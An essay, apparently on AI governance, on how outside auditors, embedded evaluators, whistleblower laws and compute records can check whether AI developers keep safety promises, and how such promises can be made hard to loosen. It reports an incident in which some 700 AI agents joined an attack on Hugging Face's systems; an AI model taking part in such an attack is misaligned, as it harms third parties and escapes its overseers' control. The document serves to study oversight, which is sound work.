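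The simplest kind of audit compares a company's documents with its promises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risks of its models. METR used public evidence, existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Such a review can expose a claim that the company's own records contradict. It is much less likely to find conduct nobody wrote down or a document the reviewers did not know to request.

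An auditor also needs a definite rule to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not make clear who has the authority to decide. If Larkfield's framework calls only for "appropriate" safeguards, its auditor will struggle to find a violation.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

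The two companies have since made different arrangements with outside organizations. METR's arrangement with Anthropic began in October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described its terms. OpenAI signed agreements in November with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe many of the conditions. Apollo's conditions are among the most detailed.

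| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, insecure or proprietary |
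| Publication | No company veto over findings; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

OpenAI also chooses which of its staff Apollo may interview. Apollo cannot publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

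These assessments are still worth having, and no law required OpenAI to arrange them. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will produce evidence mainly about the models, and judging whether OpenAI keeps its promises also requires evidence about its managers.

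Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators also vary. Reuters reported that it plans three tiers of access and that only METR has reached the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. Until then, readers of an "independent evaluation" need to know which tier the evaluator is in.

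### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a breach that no auditor thought to look for. California's SB 53 and Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, protect employees who raise safety concerns. The Illinois law also creates confidential channels for reporting these concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

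SB 53's rule against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed missing safety spending might not qualify. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not list outside evaluators as recipients.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know exactly what the three did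 wrong have a reason to tell evaluators less.

### Investigating an accident

Investigators called in after an accident already know that something went wrong, so they can ask what caused it and who knew. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood examined what had happened. They reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Outsiders could not have learned this from Hugging Face alone.

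OpenAI first planned for the investigators to visit for two days. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

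OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood said that they changed its structure and tone after hearing OpenAI's feedback, but that they stood by the findings and removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next accident, and that this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, faces less of this pressure because it does not need an airline's invitation to investigate.

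### How many records must an auditor read?

An auditor with too much material can check a random sample. Suppose Larkfield promises to monitor every training run for attempts to reach the internet, but 1% of its runs break this rule. If the auditor examines n runs at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If 1% of runs break the rule, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 63% chance of finding a violation, and one who checks 300 has about a 95% chance, even if Larkfield carried out many thousands. Finding nothing in 300 runs is therefore good evidence that violations are uncommon, but not that they never happen. Sampling is poor at detecting a single dangerous exception. If only one run in a thousand breaks the rule, a check of 300 finds a violation just 26% of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

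The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation in the sample. If she notices only half of them, perhaps because she relies on AI agents to read the transcripts, her chance of catching at least one in 300 runs falls from 95% to about 78%.

These figures are meaningless if Larkfield picks the sample, because it can pick 300 runs it knows are clean. Having the auditor draw at random does not solve this if Larkfield has edited the list of runs. Someone has to establish that the list is complete, which is why the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts were so important.

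### Records of computing use

Training a large model keeps many chips busy for a long time, so a secret run is hard to hide from anyone who can see the chips' records. Suppose Larkfield's chips worked for 100 million hours last year and the runs on its list account for 92 million. Larkfield would have to explain the other 8 million before its auditor could trust the list. Similar records could have shown how much computing power OpenAI's superalignment team received.

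Brundage and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, recommended that a developer measure the computing power behind one project in great detail and report what it learned. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for governments to enforce rules on very large training runs. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep detailed records of how they trained each model. Inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched the records, partly by repeating short stretches of training. Governments would also track who owned the chips, since a developer could otherwise do forbidden training in an unregistered data center.

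If a hidden training run left fingerprints on 1% of the chips, checking 300 chips at random would find it with a probability of about 95%. Smaller runs are harder to catch, so Shavit's system would do little to detect a dangerous experiment that needed only a few chips.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, including chip security features, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs, but warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved. The access arrangements of 2026 rely on people instead. OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data and saved versions of models, but does not mention records of computing use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*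 (2026) gives information about computing power as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

### Who hires the auditor?

An auditor with full access may still keep quiet about problems to please the client, so the main questions are who appoints, pays and dismisses the auditor, and who receives the results.

Some of the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings measured again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the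 plants they audited also reduced pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of payment alone mattered. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether an AI model would deceive its developer. Still, the result supports the idea that a promise lasts longer when the party that made it neither appoints nor pays the people who check it. AI auditing has not worked this way so far.

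| Question | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | The developer |
| Who pays? | Anthropic | METR's own funders | The developer |
| Who can end the work? | Anthropic or Accenture | Anthropic or METR | The developer can hire someone else the next year |
| Who hears the results? | Not yet settled | The public, with redactions | State officials; the public gets a redacted version |

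Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, a consulting company, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Financial auditing has had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. METR is in a better financial position because it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

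Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 2028, SB 315 will require those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer pays the auditor and writes the safety framework that the developer must follow, so a company with a vague framework may pass its audit more easily than one with a strict framework.

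California's AB 1405 would have a state agency set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters, and CIO Dive says the bill includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A register would make it harder for Larkfield to hire an unqualified friend as its auditor, but Larkfield could still choose the most lenient auditor listed. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

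*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for how thorough an audit should be. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's conduct, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the paper argued that credible audits need deep and secure access to nonpublic information. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leads an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI.

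The three approaches would work better together. Illinois could require Larkfield to obtain an audit at a stated assurance level from an auditor on a public register. To follow the Gujarat experiment, the state would also have to assign the auditor and pay the fee from a fund that all developers contributed to.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some findings secret. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR said the redacted material included some of the findings that most influenced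 its conclusions about risk.

A regulator could reduce this problem by reading the full report in confidence while the public reads the redacted one. An independent referee could settle disputes over redactions, so that the company would not have the final say on whether embarrassing information counts as secret.

Evaluators can be a security risk too. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and that others later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, leaves fewer copies of secret files to steal. Companies have discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators, according to Reuters. This might protect trade secrets, but few employees would criticize their managers to an evaluator while a colleague was listening.

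Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $5 million annual audit would take 1% of revenue from the smallest company covered by the Illinois law and 0.01% from one a hundred times larger. The same fee could ruin a start-up below the law's threshold. Delay may be more expensive than the fee, since Larkfield would lose more from waiting six weeks for an auditor than from paying her. There are also few qualified evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. That money could train many more evaluators, but they would owe their careers partly to a company they were supposed to judge.

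### Acting on a breach

A detected breach changes nothing unless someone can act on it, as Pennsylvania's council of censors discovered in the 1780s.

METR has a similar limitation. It can disagree with Anthropic in public, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy and what to do about it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing after its November report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

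A state attorney general has more power than an embedded evaluator because they can sue. A court can then compel the company to produce documents and answer questions under oath, and can order it to change its conduct, none of which an evaluator can do. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations.

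Illinois's attorney general will regularly receive audit reports. According to Latham & Watkins, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises an outside test and the company releases its model six weeks early. If it earns more than $1 million in those weeks, a first fine would not deter it, even if the auditor reported everything. Under the rewritten pledge, at $20 million a day, Larkfield would owe $840 million for the same six weeks.

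## When should a promise stay open to change?

A penalty of $20 million a day would make Larkfield's testing promise very expensive to break, even if the required test turned out to be useless. People who make a rule hard to change are deciding for successors who will know more than they do and may never have agreed to the rule.

### Does the earth belong to the living?

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in Paris in September 1789 while the French were drafting a constitution, Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He began from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but may not leave it burdened with their debts. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa, spent it on food and drink, and promised that its successors would pay interest forever. He thought the successors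 would owe nothing.

Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to work out how long a promise could last. Half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the people who had agreed to a law would be dead. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right". By coincidence, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that actual constitutions also have a life expectancy of 19 years.

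Jefferson thought giving laws an expiry date was much better than relying on later generations to repeal the ones they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all obstruct a majority that wants change. His argument is even stronger against an entrenched rule, which a majority cannot repeal even without these obstacles.

Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He thought a constitution that expired regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and risk leaving the country with no government. Some debts also benefit the people who inherit them, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion. And if ordinary laws expired, property rights would expire too, and people would fight over whether to restore them.

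Madison also noticed that obstacles to passing legislation help preserve a law that stands until repealed, but make a law that needs renewal more likely to lapse. Suppose two legislative chambers and a governor would each independently support an AI testing law with probability 0.6. If the law stays in force until all three agree to repeal it, the chance of repeal is 0.4³, or about 6%. If it expires unless all three agree to renew it, the chance that it lapses is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

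Jefferson's reasoning applies less well to companies. If a fifth of Larkfield's staff leave each year, half of those who were there when it made its promise will be gone in just over three years. But their replacements will have chosen to join, and a new chief executive can read the charter before she accepts the job. Citizens who inherit a statute or a treaty have a stronger complaint, because they cannot easily leave.

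His principle can also support binding rules. He objected to the living enjoying themselves at their successors' expense, and a company that profits from a careless release may do that. A rule that prevents irreversible harm takes a choice away from today's office-holders but leaves later people with more choices. Holmes similarly argues that constitutions can protect the procedures later generations need to deliberate.

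### Waldron's case against judges

People living at the same time also disagree about who should have the last word. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) argues that courts should not be able to overrule a democratic legislature on questions of rights. Judges, like legislators, disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by majority vote. Waldron argues that letting nine judges outvote an elected legislature denies citizens an equal say. He also thinks that courts distract people from the moral question by arguing about precedents and the wording of texts. The dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex was likewise largely about what a sentence meant, and much less about whether the model was safe.

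Waldron makes his argument conditional on four assumptions, few of which hold for a company or an international AI agreement.

| Waldron's assumption | In a company | In an international AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A working democracy with universal adult suffrage | No; votes follow shares, and most people at risk have none | No; there is no elected world legislature, and some governments do not hold free elections |
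| Independent courts in good order | Only those of the state | Weak; international courts usually need governments' consent |
| A general commitment to individual and minority rights | Varies, and competes with profit | Varies widely between governments |
| Lasting disagreement in good faith about what rights require | Yes, about safety, though commercial interests affect it | Yes, though national interests affect it |

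The disagreement is real in both cases, but neither has a fair procedure for settling it. A chief executive who says that unelected outsiders should not overrule her can't rely on Waldron, because the public did not elect her either. Waldron also limits his argument to legislation and accepts that courts may require executive officials to stay within the law. His case is strongest against writing a testing rule into a national constitution, where judges could use it to strike down a later legislature's decisions about AI.

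Waldron warns that when his assumptions fail, a court would not necessarily do better, since judges may share the majority's prejudices. An outside safety reviewer may share the industry's blind spots too. Waldron also mentions speculation that American legislators take rights less seriously because they expect courts to correct them. Similarly, Larkfield's engineers might take less care if they thought the outside laboratory was responsible for safety.

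Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replied that judicial review can be justified even if courts are no better than legislatures at judging rights. If violating a right is usually worse than overprotecting it, giving both bodies a veto makes the worse mistake less common. The same reasoning can justify a second veto over decisions to weaken a safety rule, if wrongly weakening the rule is worse than wrongly keeping it.

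### Tying up somebody else

In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind about constitutions. Seip told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in his rowers' ears.

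A promise deserves more suspicion when its makers give up little by keeping it. A chief executive who plans to retire in June gives up nothing by banning untested releases starting in July. A company also gives up little when it asks the legislature for rules that its products already meet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The recommendations would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors if governments enacted them, but until then Anthropic decides how closely to follow them.

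### The wrong danger or the wrong test

Early rules can fail because the people writing them do not yet know what to measure. Biden's executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with only about 4 × 10²⁴, and its developer would not have to report it. Testing for one danger can also distract a company from another. Larkfield might spend months checking whether its model can help design a virus and very little time checking whether it can break out of its test environment.

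Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. The company admits this is a problem because developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

A company can be unsure which test to use and still settle who decides. Larkfield could leave its list of tests open to change but fix the rule that an outside laboratory must approve any change. A new test would then replace the old one without a period in which the company had no test.

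A policy's revision history could help show whether a company is using flexibility to learn. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. A researcher could classify each change as stricter, looser or neutral, and check whether it followed new evidence. If the looser changes mostly came just before releases that the old text would have delayed, commercial pressure would be a better explanation than learning.

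The same revision can be explained as a way to improve safety or as a way to loosen a limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The company also introduced monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead. It would have been foolish to make OpenAI wait for permission to monitor its models more closely. But a company also has an unusually strong reason to move a threshold when its model is about to cross it.

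### Rivals who make no promise

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors who take more risks, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its unconditional pause pledge. Anthropic says in its current policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how competitors respond. Suppose Larkfield's next model has a 1% risk of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 3% risk. If Larkfield pauses and the rival continues as before, the combined risk falls from about 4% to 3%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it adds more than about one percentage point to the rival's risk, perhaps because the rival wins Larkfield's customers and uses their money to move faster. Researchers could test this on a small scale by checking whether competitors moved up releases, gained customers or cut safety testing during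 OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for Anthropic's change to its policy and said he had pushed for it for about a year. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast", but said it had always kept the right to revise its policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments. He had earlier suggested that companies write "escape clauses" into such pledges, so that they could stop following them if a developer outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model.

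A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The critic also said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in many conversations and had never mentioned that it depended on rivals. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but had seen few specific examples.

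An escape clause answers much of the rivalry argument if someone other than the company decides when it applies. Larkfield could promise to pause unless an outside body finds that a competitor without similar safeguards is within six months of a more capable model. The promise would still apply when no such competitor is close. An unlimited right to revise would also let Larkfield respond to a close competitor, but it would let the chief executive end the pause out of impatience too.

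Anthropic has adopted a different kind of conditional promise, to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Two developers who would both prefer a joint pause may not start one if each waits for that confidence. Outside checks on computing use would help by letting each see that the other had stopped.

### Rules that suit today's leaders

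Regulators often need help from leading companies, which understand the technology best but also have a reason to describe their own practices as the only safe ones. For example, a law might require every developer to guard its model weights against theft. A newcomer that publishes its weights for anyone to use could never comply, even if it had found another way to make them safe. If the law is also hard to amend, the established companies can keep their advantage just by blocking changes.

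Governments can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as Illinois does in its audit law, and by requiring a result without specifying a method. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. But a small company can build a dangerous model, so an exemption based on revenue alone will sometimes leave one uncovered. A better rule would base the duty on the model's capabilities and adjust the paperwork or fees to the company's size.

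Keeping rules open to change does not necessarily help newcomers. Madison warned that frequent legal uncertainty would favor shrewder and more enterprising people. In AI, a company with fifty lobbyists can attend every revision of a rule, while a start-up may prefer a rule that stays the same for five years. To find out whether open rules help newcomers more than they hurt them, researchers would need to compare how many new developers enter the market before and after a rule takes effect, measure their compliance costs, and check whether regulators reject newcomers whose safety results match those of established companies.

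### Between rigidity and discretion

A promise can be hard to abandon but still possible to correct. In the chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster describes people who bind themselves by making an option available only after a delay. Delay works well against panic and haste. If a competitor's launch is six weeks away, Larkfield gains nothing from a change to its testing rule that takes effect in three months. But delay works poorly against a successor who objects to the rule and is willing to wait.

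If a company must publish its reasons for changing a promise, outsiders can compare its explanation with its own test results, and investors can object before the change takes effect. The requirement is weak if nobody can reject a bad explanation. Waldron describes "weak" judicial review, as in the United Kingdom, where courts can declare a statute incompatible with human rights but cannot refuse to apply it. A reviewer could similarly declare Larkfield's reasons inadequate and leave the company to explain why it was going ahead anyway.

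A second body's consent is harder to avoid. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to proceed that is based partly on marginal risk, the extra danger the company's model adds to what already exists. This checks the rivalry argument when managers are most likely to use it. But the trust elects most of the board, so the two approvals are not fully independent.

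Expiry dates force a fresh decision, but as Madison saw, a good rule can lapse because its supporters cannot win every vote. Jefferson's *Letter to Kercheval* later proposed a milder approach, in which a constitution provides for its own revision at stated periods. A legislature could similarly review an AI law every three years while the old text stays in force. It could also put expiry dates only on exemptions, so that inaction would restore the stricter rule.

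Lawmakers can also set a procedure and let officials adjust the numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission can change that number as technology develops, without proposing a new law, but the Parliament or the Council can block the change. This avoids years of negotiation over an outdated figure and prevents the Commission from loosening the rule unilaterally.

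### A threshold that is easier to tighten than to loosen

Suppose Larkfield tests each model on a fixed set of hacking tasks, and must install extra safeguards before releasing any model that completes at least 40% of them. The company may make the rule stricter at any time by lowering this threshold. To raise it, Larkfield must publish its reasons, give 90 days' notice and get the consent of an outside body whose members it neither appoints nor pays.

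On March 1, a new model completes 44% of the tasks. A competitor plans to launch on April 12, and the chief executive wants to raise the threshold from 40% to 50%. Even if the outside body agrees at once, the change cannot take effect before May 30, so it will not help her beat the competitor. She may as well start installing the safeguards. If the evidence shows 40% was too cautious, the company can still raise the threshold for later models.

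The rule handles some threats much better than others.

| What Larkfield does | Does the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A new chief executive tries to raise the threshold before a launch | Yes, for at least 90 days, and for longer if the outside body refuses |
| It replaces the tasks with harder ones, so the same model completes only 35% | Only if changing the test counts as loosening the rule |
| It calls a release to 1,000 customers a "trial" | Only if an outsider decides what "release" means |
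| It repeals the notice and consent requirements | Only if the same requirements protect them |
| It releases the model without the safeguards | No, unless a regulator or court can punish the breach |
| It ignores a new danger that has nothing to do with hacking | No; it may add a threshold at once, but does not have to |

Larkfield could also file a notice every month in case it later wanted to loosen the rule, so that a 90-day period was always about to end. To prevent this, each notice should identify the evidence for the change and lapse if the company does not use the notice within a month.

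The outside body will sometimes approve dangerous changes and block harmless ones. Suppose one in five proposals to raise the threshold is dangerous, and the body blocks 80% of the dangerous ones but also 30% of the harmless ones. For every five proposals, it blocks an average of 0.8 dangerous changes and 1.2 harmless ones. Requiring its consent is worthwhile if a dangerous change does more than 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one. If only one proposal in fifty is dangerous, that ratio rises to about 18. Fallon's reasoning therefore supports the consent requirement only when dangerous proposals are fairly common or their consequences are very serious.

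It may be unclear whether tightening or loosening a rule is safer. A stricter hacking threshold might keep a model away from criminals, but also from hospitals that need it to find flaws in their own systems. When a government sets the threshold, an official could tighten it overnight to punish a company the administration dislikes. A public authority should therefore have to give reasons for tightening a rule as well as for loosening one, and companies should be able to challenge the tightening in court.

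Making a rule hard to loosen can also discourage a company from tightening it. If Larkfield's engineers see a worrying result that may be a measurement error, the chief executive may hesitate to lower the threshold to 30%, since she would need the outside body's consent to return to 40%. The rule could let her lower the threshold for up to six months, after which it would return to 40% automatically unless she made the change permanent. She could then act on weak evidence at once, and the outside body would still control any increase above 40%.
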